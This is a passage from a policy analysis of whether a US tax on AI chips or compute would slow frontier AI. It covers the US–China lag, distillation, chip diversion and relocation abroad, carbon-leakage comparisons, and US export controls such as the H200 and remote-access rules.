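In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. A week later, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI reported that it trailed the best US models in cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best US models to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, the best US models gained the ability to run any code about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did so well in popular rankings, however, that Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The cyber results are preliminary and cover only one field, and the two institutes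 did not convert them into a gap in months.

Some widely reported gaps can't go into the model because they are measured in benchmark scores rather than time. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a comparison of scores by Bloomberg Intelligence, but a 6% difference in score could represent two months of progress or ten.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a separate measurement. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. According to NDTV, UK AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The Decoder reported that the institute's figure for the start of 2025 was six to ten months. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre put the general gap at three to six months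 in an April 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East that cited Epoch's research.

The lag of the best Chinese model can differ from the lag of the best open-weight model, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and a US company can release an open one. People often use the two lags interchangeably because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. If the United States levies the tax and China is the rival, L is the lag of the best Chinese model, open or closed. The open-weight lag shows how soon developers in every other country can start from a nearly current system without anyone's permission.

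CAISI compared publicly released models. Its eight-month estimate understates the US lead if US companies hold back better systems for longer than Chinese companies do, and overstates it if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

For a moderate tax, this uncertainty hardly matters. In the table above, a 20% cut in US compute delays the leader by at most 2.8 months, which is less than the shortest lead in Epoch's data. So the world frontier would be delayed by the same amount, even if China's developers learned nothing from US systems. A tax that halved US compute would delay the leader by up to 8.7 months, and the delay to the world frontier would then depend on f.

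### How much of the delay spreads to followers

Nobody can observe the same follower with and without a delay in the leading country, so f must be estimated from indirect evidence about how much followers copy. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute can stay close to them. The smaller Chinese laboratories are in roughly this position. The paper considers copied ideas and copied outputs separately.

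Ideas spread through papers, gossip and people changing jobs, and because a successful product proves that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several competitors had their own within months. DeepSeek's version may have needed a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of o1's compute a guess.

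Followers still have to do much of the work themselves. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get the results they needed from US papers. Developers in the leading country also learn from followers.

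Developers can save more compute through distillation, in which they have a stronger model answer a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

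Distillation saves only so much, because much smaller models can't learn everything the original can do. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of hard science questions, against 71.5% for the original, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Developers also need to do their own trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. A leading company can make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

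The best available number for f is second-hand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a sixteenfold US advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about 6.5 months. If Chinese developers reach a given capability halfway between the date they could manage alone and the date US developers reach it, then delaying the US by two months delays China by one, and f is 0.5. That last step is an assumption, and copied ideas would raise f.

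The value of f is also unlikely to stay the same as the gap closes. A company that only copies can't overtake the company it copies from, however long the leader is delayed, so its f is effectively 1 once it has caught up. Epoch similarly says that copying and distillation mainly help developers with little compute catch up, and that only their own discoveries could put them in front. The rival in the table's second row would lead by five months only if it kept up its old pace with nobody ahead to learn from. If it published its models, as Chinese companies often do, the US developers could distil them.

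Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, and it wants to stop this copying. According to Heffernan, China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing distillation and closing loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its estimate deserves some suspicion.

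If Anthropic is right, measures against copying would increase the lead (L) and reduce the share of the delay that also slows followers (f). A larger L lengthens the delay the leader can take before it is overtaken, while a smaller f shortens it. With a lead of 18 months and f at 0, a 12-month delay reaches the world in full and leaves the leader six months ahead. With the present lead of about seven months and f at 0.5, the same delay leaves it one month ahead. A country planning a heavy tax would therefore be better off stopping the copying first, provided that this really added 11 months to its lead.

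### Whether the tax slows the leading laboratories at all

So far, d has meant the delay if frontier developers lose the same share of compute as everyone else in the country. They might lose much less, because most AI chips are used for work other than frontier development, and the leading laboratories could keep buying chips while other users stop.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20% to 30%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but their frontier laboratories had perhaps 15%, because Google rents out much of its share and both companies use many chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. The five laboratories together probably used less than half.

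Epoch describes these figures as more tentative than its usual data. The OpenAI figure is the firmest, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world total could be 16 million H100-equivalents or only 12 million, because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running.

Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's compute, and the five laboratories use 40%, all of it in the United States. That leaves 32% for other US users. If a tax cut US compute by a fifth, the country would lose 14.4 percentage points, and the laboratories could keep all their chips if the other users gave up 45% of theirs. If the tax cut US compute in half, only 36 points would remain. That is less than the laboratories were using, so they would have to slow down even if they had every remaining chip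 in the country.

Outbidding other users by that much is expensive but not implausible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that chip production is a binding constraint on the build-out and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. For now, a laboratory that wants more chips has to get them from somebody else, and the richest laboratories already do. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic caused much of the increase.

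These companies could probably afford a moderate tax as well. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a 25% tax were fully passed on to buyers, it would raise total costs by at most about 12.5%, adding no more than about $6 billion to that spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

So a 20% cut in national compute might delay the frontier by much less than 2.2 months. Smaller US developers, universities and companies that run other people's models would bear most of the cut, while the leading US laboratories would stay on schedule and about as far ahead of China as before. ITIF would then be right that the tax hardly slowed AI worldwide, but this outcome would undermine its other claim, that the United States would lose ground.

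As the frontier laboratories grow, they will find it harder to make up for a cut in compute by outbidding other users. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's total tripled each year. Epoch calculates that if the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Few other users would then be left to outbid, so almost any cut in US compute would reduce the compute available to the frontier laboratories.

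## Chips and data centres that move to untaxed countries

A tax that cuts compute in one country can leave the world with almost as much as before. Leakage is the increase in compute abroad that the tax causes, as a share of the decrease at home. If a US tax cuts US compute by 100,000 H100-equivalents and compute elsewhere rises by 60,000 as a result, leakage is 60% and world compute falls by only 40,000.

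A destination tax, such as an import duty or a tax on data centres, leaks through diversion and relocation. Diversion happens when foreign companies buy chips that US companies would have bought without the tax. Relocation happens when US companies buy as many chips as before but install them in another country. A diverted chip and a relocated chip add equally to leakage, but they affect the frontier differently. Diversion may leave a US laboratory with fewer chips, whereas a laboratory that relocates its chips, for instance to Canada, can still use all of them, so its next system need not be delayed.

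### Diverted chips

Diversion is easiest to work out for a competitive market, where no seller is large enough to set the price. A US tax reduces US demand for chips, so the price before tax falls. At the lower price, foreign buyers buy more chips and factories make fewer.

Suppose the world buys 10 million H100-equivalents a year, and foreign buyers take 2.8 million of them. Suppose also that when the price falls by 1%, foreign buyers buy 1% more and factories make 0.2% less. A 1% fall then sends 28,000 more units abroad and cuts production by 20,000, so US purchases must have fallen by 48,000. Leakage is the share of that fall offset by extra foreign purchases, which here is 28,000 out of 48,000, or 58%.

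The general formula has three inputs: s is the foreign share of demand, e is the percentage by which foreign purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and n is the percentage by which production falls. If world sales are Q and the price falls by x per cent, foreign purchases rise by s·e·x per cent of Q and production falls by n·x per cent of Q. The decrease at home is the sum of these. Q and x cancel, which leaves:

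leakage = s·e / (s·e + n)

The formula does not include US buyers' sensitivity to price. That sensitivity affects how far the price falls, but not what share of the chips they give up goes to foreign buyers and what share is never made. The formula is exact only for a small tax.

| Response of supply (n) | All foreign buyers (s = 0.28) | Without China (s = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply (0) | 100% | 100% |
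| 0.2 | 58% | 47% |
| 1 | 22% | 15% |

The table assumes that e is 1 throughout, and its results are illustrations, not forecasts. The 28% is the non-US share of AI compute since 2022. The right-hand column assumes that export controls stop Chinese companies from buying any of the extra chips. If we instead used the US share from the first half of 2026, which was 78%, leakage at n = 0.2 would be 52%.

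There is little evidence for the value of e. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates that a 25% tariff would reduce US consumption of information and communications technology by 26%, which implies an elasticity of about 1 if the whole tariff reaches buyers. But this estimate is for US demand, not foreign demand. ITIF also puts the reduction at only $12.5 billion, so its model must start from a market of about $48 billion, which is about a third of the value of the processing units that Hsiao counted entering the United States in six months.

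A tax that cut US purchases by 20% would free 14.4% of the world's new compute. At 58% leakage, foreign buyers would take 8.4 percentage points of that, and the world total would fall by 6%. At 22% leakage, it would fall by about 11%. If supply were fixed, the total would not fall.

A 20% cut might also take a higher tax than suggested by the examples that assume the tax is fully passed on to buyers. If US buyers are as sensitive to price as foreign ones and n is 0.2, a 10% tax lowers the sellers' price by about 6%, so US buyers pay only about 4% more.

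### Nvidia's prices and the limits on supply

Nvidia's market share is too large for the competitive model to fit well. It can set its prices, and it can charge different prices in different countries as long as buyers can't easily resell chips across borders.

If Nvidia's suppliers had spare capacity, a US tax might not divert any chips to other countries. Nvidia's most profitable price in Germany depends on what German buyers will pay and what one more chip costs to make. A US tax changes neither, so Nvidia would sell fewer chips in the United States, sell the same number in Germany and order fewer from TSMC.

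If Nvidia already sells everything its suppliers can make, nearly every chip that US buyers give up goes abroad. Nvidia's margins are so large that it would cut foreign prices rather than leave capacity unused.

Nvidia may also charge less than buyers would pay and make them wait for delivery. If foreign buyers are waiting, they take the chips US buyers give up, at the old price. Pass-through and leakage are then both close to 100%, equivalent to a very large e in the formula. If US buyers are waiting too, the tax may only shorten the queue. A laboratory willing to pay $50,000 for a $40,000 chip keeps buying after a $10,000 tax, so no compute moves abroad.

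The effect on the world's compute depends mainly on whether suppliers are at capacity, and they probably are for now. Besides the processor, a leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a common base. A shortage of any of these limits the number of finished chips. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that shortages will raise prices, particularly for memory. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that the supply of critical inputs can't keep up with demand. CCIA's members would pay these tariffs, but CNAS, which has less at stake, also described chip production as a binding constraint.

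CCIA's own trade statistics are less helpful. They show that the United States bought 9% fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, at more than three times the average price. That could reflect a shortage, but a 2025 AI server contains far more computing power than a 2019 server, and much of the assembly has moved to Taiwan.

Supply becomes more flexible with time. CSIS reports that a US chip factory takes over three years on average from permitting to first production, and a Taiwanese one about a year and a half less. For the first year or two of a tax, n is therefore likely to be close to zero and diversion close to complete. After that, manufacturers can respond to weaker demand from the buyers of most of the world's AI chips. Since capacity is growing so quickly, they would probably build fewer new factories rather than close existing ones. They would have little reason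 to do that for a tax they expected Congress to repeal in two years, so a permanent tax would reduce the world's compute by more than a temporary one.

Even complete diversion might not prevent a delay to the most advanced AI systems. In the 58% example, buyers outside the United States get 30% more new compute than they otherwise would, but few of them are close to building frontier systems. If a cloud company in Frankfurt installs the extra chips and rents them to banks, it adds to the world's compute without making up for a delay at OpenAI. The world's best systems could still arrive late by the full US delay if the US laboratories lose compute and do not rent the diverted chips, and if Chinese developers do not get those chips either.

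### Training abroad

An import duty depends on where a chip is installed, so engineers in San Francisco can avoid it by running a cluster in Alberta remotely and copying the finished model back to US servers. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing data centres' electricity or water may lead AI companies to move computation offshore, and a chip tax creates the same incentive. A yearly tax on data-centre use would also give owners a reason to export chips they had already installed.

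Training is easier to move than most of what data centres do. According to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in November 2026 that streaming, games and business software have to run close to their customers because "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey." No customer waits for each step of a training run, so a laboratory can train a model wherever there is power. A US chip tax would therefore leave many services for US customers in place and push hardest on frontier training, the activity it was meant to slow, to move abroad.

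Whether a laboratory would move depends on how much tax it would save and how long the move would take. CSIS uses an estimate of $10 million per megawatt for buildings, cooling and power equipment, or about $10 billion for a one-gigawatt site. By CSIS's cost shares, the whole site would cost about $29 billion, including nearly $16 billion of chips. A 25% chip tax would come to about $3.9 billion, which the laboratory would save by building abroad.

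If a $40,000 chip earns $15,000 a year, the site's chips earn almost $500 million a month. Opening eight months late would lose the company about as much revenue as it saved in tax, though it would also avoid running costs during the delay. A company that had already secured land and grid power in Texas would probably stay there and pay the tax. One that had not yet chosen a site would compare waiting times, and the wait in the United States might not be the shortest.

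In 2026, US voters favoured limiting data centre development in 52 of 53 ballot measures across 13 states, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Bragg (2026), *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* reports more than 500 US moratoriums, or official pauses, on building data centres. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the House has yet to act on it, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. These obstacles push data centres abroad even without a tax, and a tax would add to them.

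Other governments are offering sites for data centres. A planned UAE-US campus in Abu Dhabi would have five gigawatts of capacity, more than two and a half times what all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025. Stargate UAE, a cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati company G42, would account for one gigawatt of that. Saudi Arabia's Humain wants more than six gigawatts by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), although its latest project with Nvidia is only 84 megawatts. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have multi-billion-dollar projects in Canada, according to Riehl's *Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada*, and Alberta hopes to attract $100 billion of construction.

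US export rules make some of these places less attractive. According to Holland & Knight, the licence rule that covers Malaysia also applies to Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters to the UAE need a licence unless the deal involves only preapproved entities. Canada and Finland are not among the countries listed, so a laboratory could move there without this difficulty.

Relocation would probably be slow at first. A laboratory can quickly rent space in existing foreign data centres, but it needs thousands of chips in one place, and other customers occupy most of that space. The US share of new compute has been rising despite cheaper or friendlier sites elsewhere, which suggests US companies have strong reasons to build at home. Over several years these reasons might not outweigh a heavy tax, because a company building a new site anyway can choose another country.

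### Two estimates of what tariffs would do to US data centres

CSIS and CCIA have each estimated what a chip tariff would cost the US build-out. The tariffs they studied were not meant to slow AI, but they would tax the same hardware.

CSIS starts from $2.7 trillion of US data-centre investment by 2030, of which chips make up about 54%, or $1.44 trillion. It calculates that a 100% tariff on all imported chips and products containing them would add $1.44 trillion, raising the total by 53%. This appears to be a mistake. CSIS says that the United States imports about 60% of the semiconductors it uses, but its total treats every chip as imported. With 60%, the extra cost would be about $860 billion, or 32%. At a 25% rate it would be $216 billion, or 8% of the total, instead of $360 billion, or 13%. (For AI chips specifically, the import share could well be higher than 60%.)

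The tariff's exemptions matter at least as much as its rate. CSIS finds that exempting chips imported on their own while taxing servers would cut the burden by only about 20%, because about 80% of the chips that the United States imports arrive inside other products. Exempting every company with US manufacturing operations or plans would leave almost no extra cost, because most of the large buyers and sellers would qualify.

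CSIS calculates the cost if companies build as planned. It doesn't estimate how many data centres they would cancel or where the chips would go. An earlier CSIS commentary, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, equated $75–100 billion of extra cost over five years with 15 to 20 fewer large data centres. CSIS also expected the richest companies to absorb the increase in the short term while smaller laboratories lost access to frontier compute, which is consistent with the leading laboratories' ability to outbid others.

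CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimates how many projects would change. It multiplies the share of data-centre spending that goes on computing equipment (78%), the imported share of that equipment (80%) and the tariff rate (25%) to get the equivalent of a 15.6% tax on building a data centre. CCIA assumes that the tariff applies to whole servers and that nearly all of the cost passes through to buyers, so its figure is higher than CSIS's would be for the same rate.

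It then assumes how much of each kind of builder's planned investment would be delayed beyond 2030, moved abroad or cancelled:

| Builder | Share of build-out | Affected share | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies paying from their own funds | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers that borrow to build, and AI-focused operators | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies' sites, shared sites and projects likely to go abroad | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

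The total is 20%, or about $450 billion between 2026 and 2030. In October, CCIA doubled its estimate to $900 billion for 2027–2031, mainly because companies had since planned more data centres.

CCIA based the affected shares on judgement rather than measurement. It also paid for CSIS's brief, so the two sources are not independent. CCIA's 20% is high for a tax that raises costs by 15.6%, which would reduce what companies built by 13.5% if they kept their budgets fixed. CCIA reaches 20% largely by assuming that the tax would wipe out the expected returns of builders who rely on debt. It may be right about those builders, but their difficulties are not evidence that frontier developers would leave.

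The estimate combines relocation with cancellation, so total leakage depends on the split. Suppose the borrowers cancelled everything in their row and everyone else moved everything in theirs abroad. Then 8 of the 20 points would relocate, and the other 12 would be cancelled, freeing up chips for other buyers. At 58% diversion, foreign companies would take about 7 of those 12 points, bringing total leakage to about 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. So even on CCIA's figures, a tariff that cut the US build-out by 20% might reduce the world's compute by much less.

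### What carbon prices suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem with carbon taxes for decades. A country that taxes carbon emissions burns less oil and coal, which lowers world fuel prices and encourages other countries to burn more. This resembles the diversion of chips to untaxed countries. The country's steel and cement makers may also lose business to untaxed factories abroad, which resembles the relocation of data centres.

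Most models of carbon pricing predict modest leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies and found a typical range of 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. At that mean, other countries would emit about 14 more tonnes for every 100 tonnes that the countries with a carbon price save.

Studies of actual carbon prices have often found even less leakage. Since 2005, the European Union has required power plants and heavy industry to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence in European manufacturers' trade that this system had caused leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied multinational companies, which could easily have shifted production to their own factories elsewhere, and found no evidence that they did so between 2007 and 2014. However, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that the Kyoto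 Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, led countries with binding targets to import about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without such targets.

These results are mildly reassuring about relocation, since they show that companies don't always move abroad when a government taxes them. But carbon prices were low for much of the period, and the EU gave exposed industries many of their allowances free. A chip tax heavy enough to slow AI would presumably not give laboratories similar relief. Cement is also expensive to transport relative to its price, which discourages making it far from the customer, whereas a laboratory can send a trained model across the world at almost no cost.

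Diversion could be much worse for chips than for fuel in the short run, because chip factories running near full capacity will find other buyers for any chips that taxed buyers give up. But the United States buys a far larger share of the world's AI chips than the EU does of the world's fuel, so relatively few foreign buyers are available to take the chips it gives up. The formula's 22% falls within the range of the carbon models, but only because the formula assumes that supply responds fully to price.

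Compute leakage is also a less exact measure of a policy's lost benefit than carbon leakage. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but a chip's effect on AI progress depends on who uses it. Sending 50,000 chips to a European video service adds as much to leakage as letting a US laboratory move 50,000 chips to Canada, but only the move to Canada helps the laboratory stay on schedule.

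### Border adjustment

A border adjustment can reduce carbon leakage by charging imports for the emissions that went into making them, so that foreign steel is taxed roughly as much as domestic steel. Some proposals also refund the tax on exports. The EU's version applies from January 2026 to imports of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, border adjustments reduced the mean leakage estimate from 14% to 6%.

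The equivalent for a chip tax would be a charge on AI services that companies compute abroad and sell at home. Suppose a US laboratory avoids a duty of $10,000 per chip by installing 100,000 chips in Canada, saving $1 billion, and then trains a model on them for 100 days. If the chips last five years, the training run uses about 5.5% of their life, so the model's share of the unpaid duty is about $55 million. If 60% of the model's sales are to US customers, the charge would collect $33 million. The rest of the compute would serve foreign customers or produce other models, which the government would have to assess separately.

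Collecting this would be difficult because customs officers can't measure a trained model the way they weigh steel. The model might enter the country as a file, or it might stay in Canada and answer American customers' questions from there. The tax authority would have to rely on developers' records of which chips they used, for how long and for which model. It would also have to decide how to charge for experiments, which use most of the laboratories' compute and never reach a customer. Senator Wyden's plan to tax services from orbiting data centres faces a similar problem, but a charge on customers' payments is simpler than one based on the chips behind each model.

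Foreign developers whose governments already taxed data centres in other ways would also call a border adjustment unfair. The United States made a similar complaint in November 2026, when the State Department objected to a proposed EU-wide tax on digital services on the grounds that such taxes discriminate against US companies, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Politico. When France, Austria and Italy introduced their own digital taxes, the first Trump administration threatened to retaliate. A US charge on European AI services would invite the same response from European governments.

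Even a perfect border adjustment would not affect most diverted chips. If a German company buys a chip that a US company gave up and uses it to serve German customers, there is no US sale to tax.

### President Trump's threat to tax overseas data centres

Taxing the owner would be a more direct way to stop relocation. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said US companies building data centres abroad would face a "tremendous tax". He gave no rate and said he hadn't yet told his officials. His one example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

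Trump was not trying to slow AI. He said China would "take all of" the overseas data centres, and Gulf News connects his remarks with an export rule his administration had issued that Monday to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US chips abroad. He also urged American communities to accept data centres and make the companies pay to build there.

Little has followed. The White House repeated the remarks in a summary but published no policy that day. That Sunday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hadn't discussed the idea with Trump and interpreted it as a concern about moving technology overseas. Microsoft's Smith replied that there was room to discuss keeping the most advanced training in the United States, but services for foreign customers had to run abroad. Alberta's government said it would wait and see. Jaxson Khan, a former Canadian policy adviser who now runs an AI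 company, told Riehl he expected the threat to fade after the technology companies lobbied.

Trump would probably need Congress to tax overseas data centres. Bragg notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Many of them want tighter rules for AI companies, so they might support the tax, but perhaps only if domestic data centres were taxed too, which Trump would dislike.

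On its own, Trump's tax would keep more compute in the United States without reducing how much US companies buy. Combined with a domestic chip tax at a similar rate, it would remove most of the advantage of relocating, because a US laboratory would pay whether it built in Texas or Alberta. Congress would also have to cover rented capacity, or a laboratory could avoid the tax by renting an entire data centre built by G42 or Humain.

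A broad version of the tax would also affect the services that Smith says can't move. If Microsoft and Google stopped building in Europe and the Gulf, local companies would want to serve those companies' customers and would need chips to do it. The National reports that some businesses in the region already see the threat as an opportunity. Computing capacity abroad might hardly fall, but US laboratories would no longer own the chips and would have to outbid local customers to use them.

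## Export controls combined with a chip tax

A tax on US companies' overseas data centres would discourage them from moving their chips abroad, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from buying the chips that US companies gave up. An export control, which legally limits the sale of certain goods to certain countries or users, can block those purchases.

An import duty or other destination tax leaves the price of a chip in China unchanged or lowers it. An export control limits how many chips Chinese companies can get and how good those chips are.

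A limit on quality can also raise the price of compute steeply. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban of April 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while an H100 sold for about $25,000. The H20's fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its rated speed suggests, but even if it were worth twice its rating, Chinese buyers would still have paid over 60% more for their compute.

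### Four combinations of tax and control

The table below extends the earlier example of diverted chips, in which the world buys 10 million H100-equivalents a year. The United States already has export controls and taxes hardly any of the AI chips it uses, so "control only" is roughly the present situation.

The other rows depend on how many chips China would buy if it could. The example uses a guess of 3 million at today's price, three times what China gets now. As before, when the price rises 1%, buyers take 1% fewer chips and factories make 0.2% more. The tax is a 25% duty on chips installed in the United States. Under the export control, China gets 1 million chips whatever the price, counting smuggled and Chinese-made ones. The last column shows how long China would take to reach the present US level, assuming compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

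| Policy | US compute | Chinese compute | Elsewhere | US-to-China ratio | China's compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Tax only | 5.5 million | 2.9 million | 1.7 million | 1.9 | 7 months |
| Control only | 7.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 7.2 | 20 months |
| Both | 6.6 million | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 6.6 | 19 months |

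With neither policy, Chinese and US companies compete for the same chips, and the price is 16% higher than today. Adding only the tax reduces US compute by 11% and increases China's by 11%. Chinese developers would probably want the extra chips, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer to train on Western chips whenever they can get them.

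With only the export control, US companies buy many of the chips that Chinese companies can't. If the United States then adds the tax, its compute falls by 8%, and the chips it gives up go to Europe, the Gulf and other places instead of China. The ratio of US to Chinese compute falls only from 7.2 to 6.6. The tax would shorten the US lead in compute by about two months without the control, but by less than one month with it.

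The control also offsets the tax's effect on US companies. In this example, they end up with more compute under both policies than under neither, because the control removes some of the competition for chips. If China would buy only 2 million chips without a control, US companies would have almost the same compute in both cases. A government that introduced both policies at once to slow AI might therefore not slow its own developers at all. The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since 2022, so its companies have already benefited from the reduced competition, and a tax introduced now would reduce their compute.

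### The H200 rule and what China bought

The example assumes a fixed limit on Chinese purchases, but the limit has changed several times. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department normally refused licences to sell chips as good as Nvidia's H200 to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then switched to case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Better chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, remained off limits.

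The rule limits quantity as well as quality. According to Mayer Brown, an exporter must certify that the total processing performance it sends to China and Macau is less than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also show that the Chinese order will not delay shipments to US customers or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.

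A US chip tax would make the first condition stricter and the others easier to meet. If US customers bought 400,000 H200s, China could buy just under 200,000. If a tax cut US purchases to 320,000, China's limit would fall to 160,000. But the tax would leave foundries with more spare capacity, so exporters could more easily show that a Chinese order delayed no US customer. The 50% limit is the more useful safeguard because checking it takes only arithmetic, whereas a claim about what a foundry would otherwise have made is hard to check.

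Neither condition mattered much at first, because the Chinese government discouraged the purchases. Mayer Brown relays reports from January that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Nvidia's chief executive said in March that the company was restarting H200 production for customers in China (photo caption in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). But by April, China still hadn't received any H200s, according to Feith's testimony to a US Senate committee (2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

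Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who wants tighter controls, suggests several possible reasons. Some Chinese officials may want to force developers to rely on Huawei's chips. Others may hope that the United States will eventually allow Blackwell exports, or may think that Chinese companies already get better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad. The Chinese government had also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its export ban in July 2025.

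Chinese import restrictions protect a US tax in the same way as US export controls, since chips that US companies give up can't then go legally to China. But the US government can't rely on China keeping these restrictions, because if a US tax made H200s cheaper and more plentiful, Chinese officials would have more reason to let them in.

### The rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could also use chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced US chips as controls on China tightened, and how data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 is that chips abroad supplied about a fifth of Chinese companies' compute.

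A US chip tax would have made the problem worse. Feith pointed out that Chinese companies could rent chips even in Ashburn, Virginia. An import duty would have raised chip rental prices there but not in Malaysia, where chips diverted from US buyers might even have lowered them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to end this. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. A training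 run that used 50,000 H100s for 100 days would take more than 18 years on 750 of them, so the threshold is far below frontier scale.

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that later starts serving such companies above the threshold must get a licence first, and one that already does so has until mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users.

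Exporters must ask about their customers' customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and that being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. If a data centre refuses to say who uses its chips and the exporter can't resolve the doubt, the exporter needs a licence.

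The rule has a separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. US companies are exempt as long as the exporter reports each transaction to BIS in a monthly report. So the rule does little to stop a US laboratory from avoiding a US chip tax by building in Malaysia. But the reports must include the product, its performance, the quantity, the destination and the end users, and this is most of the information the government would need to tax the laboratory's chips there.

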